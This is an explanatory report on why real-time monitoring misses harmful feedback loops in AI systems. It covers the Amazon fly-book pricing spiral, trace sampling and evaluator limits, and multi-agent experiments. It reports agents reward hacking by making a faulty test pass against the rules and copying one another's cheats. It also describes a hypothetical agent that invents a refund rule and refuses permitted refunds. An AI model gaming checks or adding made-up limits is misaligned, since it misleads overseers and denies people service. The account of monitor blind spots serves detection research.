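# Why real-time monitoring struggles to detect harmful feedback loops in large AI systems

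## Feedback loops, emergent behaviour and monitoring tools

A feedback loop is a chain of effects by which a system's output changes its own later input. Thermostats and bank runs both involve one. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems form feedback loops whenever their outputs affect the data they later read. A recommendation changes what people click on, and the clicks shape the next recommendation. An AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor, writes a file and reads it again an hour later. Most of these loops are harmless, and many are useful. Some turn a small error into a large one, which can happen even when every component works as specified.

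Companies that run large AI systems monitor them in use and set alarms for crashes, slow replies and rising error rates, which usually point to a faulty part. A harmful feedback loop may contain no faulty part, so these alarms can miss it. Whether an alarm can come in time also depends heavily on how fast the loop grows.

### Gain, delay and doubling time

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, borrow the terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time. In an open-loop system, signals run only from input to output, while in a closed-loop system some of the output comes back as input.

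Suppose a small disturbance d enters a closed loop. Each lap multiplies it by a factor g, the loop gain, so after n laps it has become d × gⁿ. At a gain of 0.5, a disturbance of 100 shrinks to 50, then 25, and is soon too small to distinguish from noise. At a gain of 1.5, it grows to 150, then 225, and exceeds 5,700 on the tenth lap. At a gain of exactly 1, it stays the same size.

The loop delay is the time one lap takes. Together with the gain it fixes the doubling time, the time a growing loop takes to double its effect:

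doubling time = loop delay × ln 2 ÷ ln g

With a gain of 1.05, a disturbance doubles after about 14 passes through the loop. That takes about 14 seconds if the loop closes once a second, but about 14 months if it closes only when a company retrains its model each month.

A loop with a gain above 1 is called amplifying, and one that shrinks disturbances is called stabilising. Textbooks call these positive and negative feedback, which causes confusion because some writers use "negative" for any loop with bad results. Pagan and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the labels. An amplifying loop may hit a limit and level off, and a stabilising loop can still overshoot and swing back and forth. The gain of a real system can also change with its operating conditions, so the formula holds only while g is constant.

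A feedback loop can level off at a bad result, as one of their simulations shows. They modelled a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, the second less interested on average in the item on offer. Users who got no recommendation left, and each newcomer came from the first group with a probability equal to that group's current share. After 10,000 steps, the second group had fallen from 504 members to 89, and it stayed at that level. A monitor designed to detect runaway growth would have recorded a decline that slowed and stopped, a pattern that also occurs in recovery. In another of their simulations, the loop was beneficial. The platform initially underestimated one group's interest, and data on that group's clicks corrected the error.

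### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

The clearest worked example dates from 2011 and involves no machine learning. In April of that year, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on how fruit flies develop. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies. The AI Incident Database lists profnath's price as $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook's as $2,198,177.95.

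Both prices had risen by the next day, and Eisen began reloading the page. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) worked out the two rules behind the increases. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. The loop therefore had a gain of about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589) and a delay of one day, so the price doubled every 2.9 days. Ten daily cycles take bordeebook's first observed price to about $23.70 million, which agrees with the peak Eisen saw on 18 April. The ten days also match the dates in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which has him watching from 8 to 18 April.

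Each rule made some commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and was counting on its better customer ratings to win an order, which it would then fill by buying from someone else, hence the markup. An auditor checking either program against its rule would have passed it every day. Either seller could have seen its own price climbing by 27% a day, but neither rule on its own accounts for the climb. From profnath's side, a competitor kept raising its price and profnath kept following. The loop is visible only when the two rules are multiplied together, which nobody at either firm was doing. Had both programs undercut by the same 0.17%, the gain would have been about 0.997 and the price would have fallen instead, halving roughly every 200 days.

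As Eisen pointed out, neither program had a sanity check on its output. A crude price ceiling would have stopped the climb, which is a fair objection to treating the case as proof that loops are hard to catch. But setting a ceiling depends on knowing which prices are implausible, such as a million dollars for a book about flies, and a ceiling catches the loop only late in the climb. Nobody recorded the starting price. If it was near $134.97, bordeebook's price after the correction, the same gain implies about 41 daily cycles, or nearly six weeks, before anyone in the laboratory looked. The book would have cost $275 on the third day and $562 on the sixth, both unremarkable prices for a rare scientific book.

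On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. UPI (2011) reported that Eisen thought an Amazon employee had probably noticed the prices and corrected them by hand. Profnath's lower price brought Bordeebook's down to $134.97, still 1.27059 times profnath's, so Bordeebook's program was apparently running unchanged.

### The routes by which a loop closes

On Amazon the loop ran through a public price list. In AI systems the output has several ways back.

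The shortest feedback loop is the conversation itself. A language model writes each reply from a transcript that includes its own earlier replies. When an agent's tool call fails, the surrounding software normally adds the failed call and the error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested the effect of this on six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Across a fixed set of four possible actions, the probability of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect, regardless of what the software reported about the call. Commercial agents run on far larger models, so the figures may not carry over, but any agent that rereads its own transcript has the same feedback loop.

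Users create a second, slower loop. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a hypothetical search engine that has learned to treat heavily clicked results as news. It features a result it rates as newsy, the prominent position brings more clicks, and the clicks raise the rating. The paper describes the strength of such a loop with a slope β, where raising today's prediction by some amount raises tomorrow's by β times that amount, so β is in effect the loop gain per period. Users can also create a loop by leaving. Pagan and colleagues describe a speech recogniser that works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it. The new training data then comes only from native speakers, and the recogniser gets worse for those who left. This is hard to detect from the recogniser's own data, because those people no longer appear in it.

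Agents also react to one another. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents on the chat platform Discord, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with a follow-up question each time.

The exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Every message drew one reply, so the gain was about 1 and the traffic neither grew nor died out. The experiment followed a false alarm in which an owner saw two agents replying to each other, apparently without end, panicked and took one of them down. A person turned out to have been prompting the agents every few messages.

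The swings can be larger with many agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical market in which thousands of shopping agents switch to the cheapest provider at once. The surge in demand raises that provider's price, so the agents all move to the next. The market as a whole oscillates even though each price rise is a stabilising response.

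Shared files let a feedback loop outlast the conversation that started it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that an idea written into agents' memory files can survive after their working context is wiped, though they rate the present risk as limited. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) showed that a shared record of finished work can also spread reward hacking (passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task). Tools are another kind of shared file, and AI now writes many of them. Reid and colleagues cite British government research which found that the share of servers connecting agents to outside tools that showed signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

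The slowest feedback loops usually run through retraining. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a police force records crime mainly where it patrols. A model that guides such decisions and is then retrained on the resulting records inherits the pattern of its own past decisions. Pagan and colleagues note that retraining creates no feedback loop if the new data does not depend on the model's decisions.

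One decision can feed back through several of these routes. Refusing a loan may change a person's finances, their credit score, the lender's training data and the pool of people who apply. Wager and colleagues concluded that engineers cannot realistically list every route in advance in large industrial systems, where many classifiers feed into one another.

### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour appears in a whole system but not in its parts when they are examined one at a time. The runaway book price was an example. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how an AI system may work as intended when tested alone but contribute to serious harm across a network.

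Emergent behaviour can occur without a feedback loop. For the same report, researchers had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then tested how well it could answer factual questions from the result. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The loss was roughly 6% per rewrite, small enough for an editor checking any single version to let it through. Each version was passed only to the next rewrite, so there was no loop. A loop can also make the damage speed up, and it makes the source harder to identify.

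### Monitoring and its stages

Monitoring means measuring a system while it is in use to notice when something goes wrong. It depends on the system's observability, which is how far someone can work out its inner state from the data it gives off. Profnath could have monitored its own prices every minute and still not known bordeebook's pricing rule.

Monitoring starts with recording. The basic record for an AI agent is the trace, which links all the steps taken to serve one request or task. Operators often keep only a sample of traces to save money. The next step is to turn records into quantities that can be followed over time, such as drift, which is a change in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy, whatever its cause. Accuracy is the hardest of these to measure because it requires ground-truth labels, the correct answers or real outcomes used to judge an output, and these may arrive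 weeks later or never. Operators therefore also use evaluator models, which are AI models that read another system's records and flag problems.

Attributing means finding what produced the change. For a loop, this requires tracing the effect through the whole cycle, often using records that belong to different owners. Reid and colleagues describe how this tracing fails when agents from two organisations interact and each organisation logs only its own side. A person or an automated system then has to raise an alarm, usually when a measurement crosses a statistical threshold. The time between the start of the harmful change and the alarm is the detection delay. Responding comes last and requires authority as well as knowledge. An operator can shut a component off or install a circuit breaker, an automatic limit that pauses activity past a set level. Reid and colleagues also suggest compulsory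 pauses between an agent's decision and the resulting market action. Such a pause lengthens the loop delay, which leaves more time to respond even if the gain is unchanged.

Eisen carried out the first three stages with a web browser. He recorded the prices, calculated their ratios and within days had attributed the climb to two rules. But he controlled neither program, and the price kept rising for about another week.

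Engineers and vendors use the term "real-time" loosely, for checks that run at very different speeds. A filter that checks a reply before the user sees it has milliseconds, or at most a few seconds. Dashboards commonly total events by the minute. An evaluator model reading long traces may finish hours after the task ended, and its maker may still call that real-time. Whether a check is fast enough depends on the loop's doubling time. An hourly check would have been ample for a book price that doubled every 2.9 days. Fast trading programs worsened the flash crash of 6 May 2010, though later studies found that they did not cause it. The US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and an hourly check could have missed the whole fall.

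## What current tools record and which loops they catch

A monitoring system that checks every second can still miss a feedback loop if its records do not link each pass through the loop to the next. Engineers determine whether the records can do this well before any alarm, when they choose what to record and discard.

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent whose sessions all share a notes file. The agent misreads a policy page and notes that refunds above $50 need a manager's approval. When the next customer asks for a $60 refund, the agent reads the note, refuses, and records the refusal. A third session reads both entries and refuses a $40 refund to be safe. Every session finishes quickly and without an error, even as the rule gets stricter from one session to the next.

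### What a trace contains

Instrumentation is the code that writes a record each time the agent does something. Coding assistants such as VS Code Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can export these records through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for data about running software. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows an example with Copilot. Each operation produces a span, a record with a start time, an end time and labelled fields. The spans from one request form a tree, with the agent's whole run at the top and a span below it for each model call and tool call. The second refund session might produce seven spans: the run itself, three model calls, and three tool calls to read the notes, look up the order and add the new line.

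OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for a span, the record of one model call. Every span must include the operation type and the model provider, plus the error type if the call failed. Recommended fields include the model that produced the response, its settings, the number of input and output tokens, and the reason generation stopped. Spans omit prompts, responses and system instructions unless a developer opts in to recording them, because this text is likely to contain personal data.

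Under those defaults, the record of the second refund session would show roughly that the agent ran for nine seconds, called the model three times, used three tools, read 6,000 tokens, wrote 300 and stopped normally. It would omit the note about managers and the refusal. A loop inside one session is easier to spot, since sixty tool calls make an unusually long tree. But the default record also omits the arguments of each call, so an engineer could not tell whether the agent had fetched one page sixty times or sixty different pages.

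What gets recorded also depends on where the instrumentation sits. Many companies route their model traffic through a gateway, a server that can log every call. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway misses whatever the agent does locally, such as planning, retrieving documents and running tools. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway, which makes the admission more credible. A gateway log of the refund sessions would have no span for reading or writing the notes file.

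The format is also unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang writes that they still had no official release by 21 August. Until the names are final, two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry records that label the same thing differently. Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, had a similar problem. According to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, its records linked an agent's calls to those of its sub-agents only through an undocumented system of tags. Each dashboard had to decode the tags itself, and no existing dashboard could read a new tag that had already shipped.

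### Why sampling loses a loop that crosses sessions

Operators of busy systems discard most of their traces. The most common method is head sampling, in which software decides at the start of a request whether to keep its trace by applying a rule to the trace ID, which all spans of the request share. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a sample of 1% or less often represents the other traces in a high-volume system very accurately.

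A small random sample is enough to estimate an average. If 2% of a million requests fail, a 1% sample holds about 200 failures among 10,000 traces, which puts the failure rate between roughly 1.7% and 2.3%. But a sample that small rarely captures a whole chain of linked sessions. If the software keeps each session independently with probability p, it keeps all k sessions of a chain with probability pᵏ. At 1%, it keeps all three sessions in a chain of linked refunds one time in a million (0.01³), and any given two of them one time in 10,000. To have an even chance of keeping all three, the retailer would need to keep about 79% of its sessions.

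Sampling by trace ID keeps or drops all of a request's spans together, because they share the same ID. If software sampled spans separately at 1%, it would almost never keep every span of a seven-span trace. The next customer's session gets a new trace ID, however, so the software decides independently whether to keep it.

Other identifiers can link traces, but they leave gaps. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a conversation ID, which developers should fill in when they have it readily available. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, requires it on every span in a conversation. This ID links the requests within one customer's conversation, but the refund loop passes through three customers and so through three conversation IDs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a data source ID for the database or document collection that an agent draws on. Thousands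 of sessions may share the same data source ID, and it doesn't show which session read what another had written.

Newer fields can give separate sessions a shared identifier. Latitude's *Memory*, the documentation of another monitoring vendor, describes spans for each read or write of an agent's memory, with IDs for the memory store and the individual record. Latitude's software uses these spans to build a history of every record, showing each change, the session that made it, and each later search that retrieved the record. The refund loop would be plain to anyone who opened the right record's history, provided that developers had emitted a span for every memory operation and filled in the IDs. If the store ID is missing, Latitude files the operation under "(unattributed)", and if the content is missing, it can show only that something changed.

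An operator could also sample by record ID instead of trace ID, keeping every session that touched a chosen 1% of records. A loop running through one record would then have a 1 in 100 chance of being kept in full, up from 1 in a million. But head sampling decides what to keep at the start, before the agent has opened any record. The fields OpenTelemetry recommends making available for that decision cover the operation, provider, model and server, but not the conversation or the memory store.

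Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace after most or all of it has arrived, so it can keep every trace that contains an error, or every slow one. Nothing in the refund sessions is slow or broken, so it would keep them only if someone had written a rule about memory records. OpenTelemetry warns that tail sampling can require dozens or even hundreds of computers, and that a sampler that cannot keep up may have to fall back on cruder methods. An amplifying loop that multiplies traffic could therefore degrade the records just as they become important.

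Many operators can avoid this problem by keeping every trace. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling for systems that produce only tens of small traces a second or fewer, and suggests cheap storage as an alternative to deletion. A retailer of modest size could therefore keep all three refund sessions, but nobody would have a reason to compare them.

### From stored traces to an alarm

Dashboards keep even less detail than the traces. Two standard measurements for generative AI are the duration of each model call and the number of tokens it used. Both are stored as histograms, which count how many calls fell into each range. An engineer can filter them by model and compare this week with last, but the histograms omit the order of events within a session and any connection between sessions.

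In the refund case, the usual alerts would not go off. A refusal probably takes fewer steps than a refund, so costs and response times might even improve. A chart of the share of refund requests granted would show the problem clearly and quite early, but that number comes from the retailer's business records, and someone has to decide beforehand to chart it.

An evaluator model might then judge the reply, and OpenTelemetry provides a standard record for its verdict, with a score, a label and an explanation. The verdict depends on what the evaluator compares the reply with. A common check, faithfulness, tests whether the reply agrees with the material the agent read. The refusal would pass this check because it agrees with the notes, but an evaluator given the retailer's actual refund policy would fail it.

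Human review comes last and usually covers a small selection of sessions that the earlier stages have flagged. A reviewer who knows the policy would spot the false note in minutes. But the earlier stages have not flagged these sessions, so the reviewer has no reason to open them, and the first warning may well be a customer complaint.

### Where current tools work well

Loops within a single session are much easier to catch, and some of the best tools for this are very simple. A step limit ends a task after a set number of steps, and a spending cap blocks further calls once the bill reaches a set amount. Neither requires anyone to understand the loop, stored traces, or ground-truth labels. Both also act as soon as the limit is reached, with no delay between alarm and response.

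A step limit covering the whole exchange would have ended the conversation between the two Discord agents in *Agents of Chaos*. A spending cap, which suits loops that grow, probably would not have ended it, because the 60,000 tokens they used would cost only 60 cents at an illustrative price of $10 per million.

Step limits cap the number of laps around a loop, but the damage also depends on the gain. If each step is one lap, fifty steps multiply a disturbance by about 11 at a gain of 1.05 and by more than 600 million at a gain of 1.5. Operators who want an agent to work for a whole day also have to set the limit high. The count normally restarts with each new session, so the refund loop, which takes only a few steps per customer, never comes near the limit.

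A more specific tool, the repeated-call detector, compares an agent's latest tool call with the previous few and steps in when the tool and its arguments match, say, three times in a row. It runs inside the agent's own software, which has the arguments even when the exported trace omits them. It is well suited to catching the loop that Gumaan measured in small models. If the probability of a repeat stayed at the 0.54 found there, about 16% of failures would lead to three straight repeats, and the detector would catch all of those runs on the third. It would miss an agent that changed a date or page number each time. It would also interrupt an agent that was correctly checking every minute whether a long job had finished, unless someone added an exception.

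Evaluators that read the whole session can catch some of the loops that counters miss. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking only the final answer can miss looping, needless tool calls, or an unsafe action that led to a correct answer. An evaluator with the full transcript could recognise that an agent has asked the same question in five different wordings. It needs more compute than a counter because a model has to read everything, and it may not produce a result until the session has ended.

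Some monitors also work without ground-truth labels in settings where getting them would take weeks. Researchers at Stanford built one for commercial software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans, and tested it on 2,919 scans. Five separately trained models read the same scan as the software, and the radiologist uses the share that agree with it to judge how far to trust its answer. The monitor needs no access to the software's inner workings, and its warning can arrive while the patient's case is still open, so it can catch a one-off error on an unusual scan in close to real time. It would detect a feedback loop only if the loop made the software disagree with the other five models. If all six had learned the same error from similar data, they would agree and the monitor would give no warning.

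### Finding the faulty step

Flagging a bad session does not identify which step caused the failure. Researchers call that task failure attribution and have built tests for it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition: given the transcript of a task that ended in a wrong answer, the evaluator must name the earliest step whose error caused the failure. Step accuracy is the share of transcripts in which the evaluator names that step. Agent accuracy is more lenient and also counts answers that name a different step by the same agent.

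Two collections from 2025, Who&When and TRAIL, set the pattern for later ones. Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, according to *DeFA* (2026). Software assembled some of the teams, and people designed the others by hand. TRAIL contains real traces in which human annotators marked the errors. The length of these traces, about 32 spans each, is a large part of the problem.

*FALAT* (June 2026) reports some of the better results on Who&When. Its method searches backwards along the dependencies between steps. In its best configuration, it identified the right agent in 68% of the software-assembled cases and the exact step in 46%. For the hand-designed teams, it identified the agent in 73% of cases but the step in only 29.1%. Those step scores beat an earlier tool, AgentTracer, by 8.7 and 5.2 points respectively. Using a larger model did not reliably help by itself. Small models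 used alone scored near zero on steps, and medium and large ones performed inconsistently across the two types of case.

Results on TRAIL are much worse. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (October 2026), a GPT-4o judge read the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 TRAIL traces. It never picked the exact step. It came within two steps in 18% of traces, barely better than chance, since a five-step window covers about 16% of a 32-step trace. Always guessing the middle step would have found the exact one in 10% of the information-retrieval traces and 3% of the software-engineering ones. A text-based method that had looked marginally useful on Who&When also did worse than this guess on TRAIL. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far stronger, so the judge's result is weak evidence about the best evaluator a company could run today.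 It does show that success on short, tidy cases may not carry over to long, real ones.

Newer tests are larger and have better labels. Human annotators often disagree about which step was decisive, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes. Who&When Pro avoids this problem by inserting one controlled error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the runs that then fail, so the cause is known. It contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, according to *ReCast* (2026). Scoring has also become more forgiving. *DeFA* and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a test for teams of agents, both report how often an answer falls within a few steps of the correct one, which is probably close enough for an engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

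These tests are a poor fit for feedback loops, though, because they give the evaluator a task already known to have failed, with one decisive step somewhere in the transcript. In the refund loop, no session failed when judged on its own, and the first false note is in a different trace from the refusals. The Amazon book price fits even less well, because no single day contained the mistake. Training on successful runs does not solve the problem. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* describes a method called OAT that learns what successful runs look like and flags departures from them, but it would find nothing to flag in a loop made of normal-looking sessions.

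### What operators record in practice

Most companies find far less than current tools would allow. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Six groups tracked the distribution of their models' predictions, four tracked the actions the system took, and four tracked outcomes such as sales or customer satisfaction. In the refund example, the records of actions and outcomes are the ones that would reveal the loop.

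Few of the groups could trace an effect through their systems. Two had automatically generated maps of how data flowed between tables, while five described gaps that left them tracing faults by hand. One participant recalled a "pretty busy two weeks" spent connecting a rise in false positives to a changed setting far upstream. Another discovered after a few months that a filter had been dropping a quarter of the data. Both faults had a first cause upstream, which a loop does not have. Several loops could form at one of the companies, where decision rules used the output of models and passed decisions on to further models, which informed further rules.

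More alarms would not necessarily help. Some groups already had many false positives, and one found that its signal was much cleaner when it reacted only to several measurements moving together. A single alarm often has several possible explanations. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sudden drop in visits by younger users, which might come from the company's own marketing, a rival's sale or a broken data feed. The system's own recommendations could also cause such a drop.

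The widest survey of practitioners' concerns is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March as NIST AI 800-4. It drew on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The report lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. One of the papers it cites adds that nobody can record the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant, because messages take time to travel. There are also legal barriers, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent. This matters when part of a loop runs through somebody else's system.

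Rao and colleagues also list feedback loops between people and AI as a research gap. One participant described the loop between the human layer and the system layer as something "we're not thinking about enough". But the report uses the term loosely, and much of the passage concerns useful feedback, such as customer comments used to improve a model or field results used to improve pre-release tests. Elsewhere, participants raise the harmful kind. One asked how to document the ways users change their behaviour because they use these systems. Another said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. The report records what practitioners find difficult and does not measure how often loops cause harm or how often monitoring misses them.

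Evidence that the tools work is thin as well. In November 2026, Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring, 37 of them academic and the rest from industry and other practitioners. None covered a whole production system, from incoming data to business decisions. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from vendors and other non-academic writers. The review also found that software does most of the observing and detecting, while people still do much of the investigating and responding.

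Because few live tests exist, the table below is based mainly on the data each tool can read. A particular product may do better or worse than the table suggests.

| Feedback loop | Step limits and spending caps | Repeated-call detectors | Whole-session evaluators | Dashboards and drift alarms | Memory histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent repeats a failed call | Stop it, sometimes late | Catch exact repeats quickly | Can catch reworded repeats | Show it if cost or delay rises | No use unless the call involves memory |
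| Two agents keep answering each other | A step limit stops it if it covers the whole exchange; a cap may never trigger | Miss it if the wording changes | Can catch it if one record holds both sides | Likely to miss steady, cheap traffic | No use unless they write to memory |
| Many agents rush to the same provider | Miss it, since each agent takes few steps | Miss it | Miss it, since each session looks sensible | The provider's own charts show the swings | Miss it |
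| An error passes between sessions through shared notes | Miss it | Miss it | Catch it only with an outside source of truth | Show it if someone charts the decisions | Show the chain if the record is complete |
| Recommendations change what users click | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it | Show a change without its cause | Miss it |
| A model retrains on the results of its own decisions | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it | May show drift, often after a long wait for labels | Miss it |

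## Behaviour that appears only when AI agents interact

An evaluator model can read every session and still miss a loop that runs between agents, because it judges each agent against the instructions and material that agent had. In a group, much of that material is other agents' work. Whether a bad habit spreads depends on how often an agent copies what it reads and how many other agents then read the copy. Testing an agent alone measures neither, because there is no work from other agents for it to copy and no other agent reads its output.

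Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that current monitoring is likely to miss coordination that is visible only at the group level. He cited a test in which hundreds of OpenAI agents found a way to message one another. Controlled experiments now give some idea of how much group behaviour can differ from individual behaviour.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

Vaid, whose study showed reward hacking spreading through a shared record, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing the design, sample size and main comparisons in writing before it began. The agent total counts every model session as a separate agent, so a team of 16 working for three rounds adds 48.

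Every agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The rules banned bypassing tests or writing code for specific test inputs, and an agent that could not finish was supposed to write ABORT and explain why. Honest agents either submitted correct code that failed or reported the faulty test. Cheating agents made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer.

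Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. They ran on gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file. The file listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

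The file explains only part of the jump from 7% to 94%, because 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when it was still empty. Vaid traced this early cheating to a sentence telling teams that their work would count as accepted once it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence. In a cleaner comparison that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file, going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

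The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When those honest agents stayed silent, the share of live agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

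The planted cheater could not have caused most of that initial 11%. Its six neighbours made up only about 3% of the live agents in a network, so most of the first cheats must have come from agents that had not seen another agent cheat. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests that these agents cheated because they had seen honest teammates fail. In that experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates' code fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. An operator who found the planted agent and shut it down after the first round would not have stopped most of the cheating.

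### The reviewer that caught nearly every cheat

The most important result for monitoring comes from a smaller experiment in which an AI reviewer decided whether to accept each submission. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each cheat stayed in the shared record with the reviewer's label attached, and another agent read it before doing its own work. Of those 172 agents, 59 cheated.

The reviewer caught 99.4% of the cheats before the next agent started work. But 34% of the workers still cheated, compared with about 6% of the team agents that had seen an empty record in the earlier experiment. Detection did not break the loop, because later agents could still read the rejected code.

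Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An "accepted" label works as permission, and some agents cited it in their written reasoning. The code also shows agents a method, which is useful when every honest attempt has failed. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Reversing an acceptance later had a similarly limited effect, with copying falling from 96% to 68% when the record stated that an audit had overturned the decision. Vaid did not test the obvious remedy of removing rejected cheats from the record.

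### When copying turns into growth

Suppose that k other agents see each agent's work, and that each copies a cheat it sees with probability q. One cheat then leads to kq cheats on average in the next round, so kq is the loop gain, and cheating grows when it exceeds 1. If six agents see each agent's work, cheating grows at a copying rate of 17%. If 100 agents read the same file, any rate above 1% is enough.

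Vaid measured a 34% cheating rate after the reviewer's rejections. At that rate, six viewers would give a gain of about 2, or about 1.7 after subtracting the 6% who would probably have cheated anyway. Cheating could therefore grow by around 70% a round under a reviewer that almost never makes a mistake.

This model works only for the early stage of a spread. Taking 44% as a rough value for q in the 256-agent networks gives a gain of 2.6, which would raise the share of cheaters from 11% to over 100% within three rounds, but the actual share reached 30%. The model ignores that cheaters' neighbours overlap and that an agent that sees three cheats can still cheat only once. It also leaves out agents that start cheating without seeing an example, and it assumes that work is visible for just one round, whereas in a permanent record more agents can keep seeing an old cheat.

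Another omission is honest work, which competes with cheats for readers' attention. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, built this into a more careful threshold. In their chains, each agent reads k passing submissions from the agent before it and hands on only its own passing work. For small numbers of cheats, the gain is

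R = k × θ₁ ÷ u₀

where θ₁ is the probability that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among the k submissions, and u₀ is the probability that it passes when it has seen none. Take an agent that reads five submissions and copies a lone cheat 10% of the time. On easy tasks, where it passes 80% of the time, R is about 0.6 and cheating dies out. On hard tasks, where it passes 40% of the time, R is 1.25 and cheating grows, although the agent is no more willing to copy. Vaid's problems are the extreme case, since no honest solution could pass at all. That makes them a poor guide to ordinary tasks, where plenty of honest work succeeds.

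Hu and colleagues estimated R for two Gemini models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, R was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheating code included comments justifying the trick. It was below 1 without those comments and in every other case they measured. But the comments became more common and more persuasive as code passed down the chain, and the share of cheats rose sharply between the second and third agents. The gain therefore changed while the loop was running. A measurement on the first agent's plain code would have suggested that the cheating was about to fade.

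Under the same theory, hiding rejected work can stop cheating from growing. If a reviewer withholds the work it rejects, R is multiplied by the approval rate for cheats divided by the approval rate for other passing work. At an R of 3.40, cheating stops growing once cheats are approved less than 29% as often as other passing work. A reviewer that approved 1 cheat in 172 would lower R to about 0.04, even if it also rejected half of the honest work. This is a mathematical result, and Hu and colleagues did not run chains with such a reviewer. They did test reviewers with pairs of agents, one planning and the other writing the code. Every reviewer reduced the number of cheats delivered, several of them to nearly zero, but even those rejected some genuine solutions.

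### Loops that die out

In many conditions, cheating spread little or not at all. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. Zero copies in 84 trials is consistent with a true copying rate of up to about 3.5%. That rate would be far too low for cheating to grow if six agents saw each cheat, but might be high enough if 30 did.

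None of the 3,055 agents working on the second problem in the networks cheated. Since the networks used only two problems, the rise from 11% to 30% was observed on only one programming exercise, and the loop gain evidently depends on the task as much as on the agents or the network.

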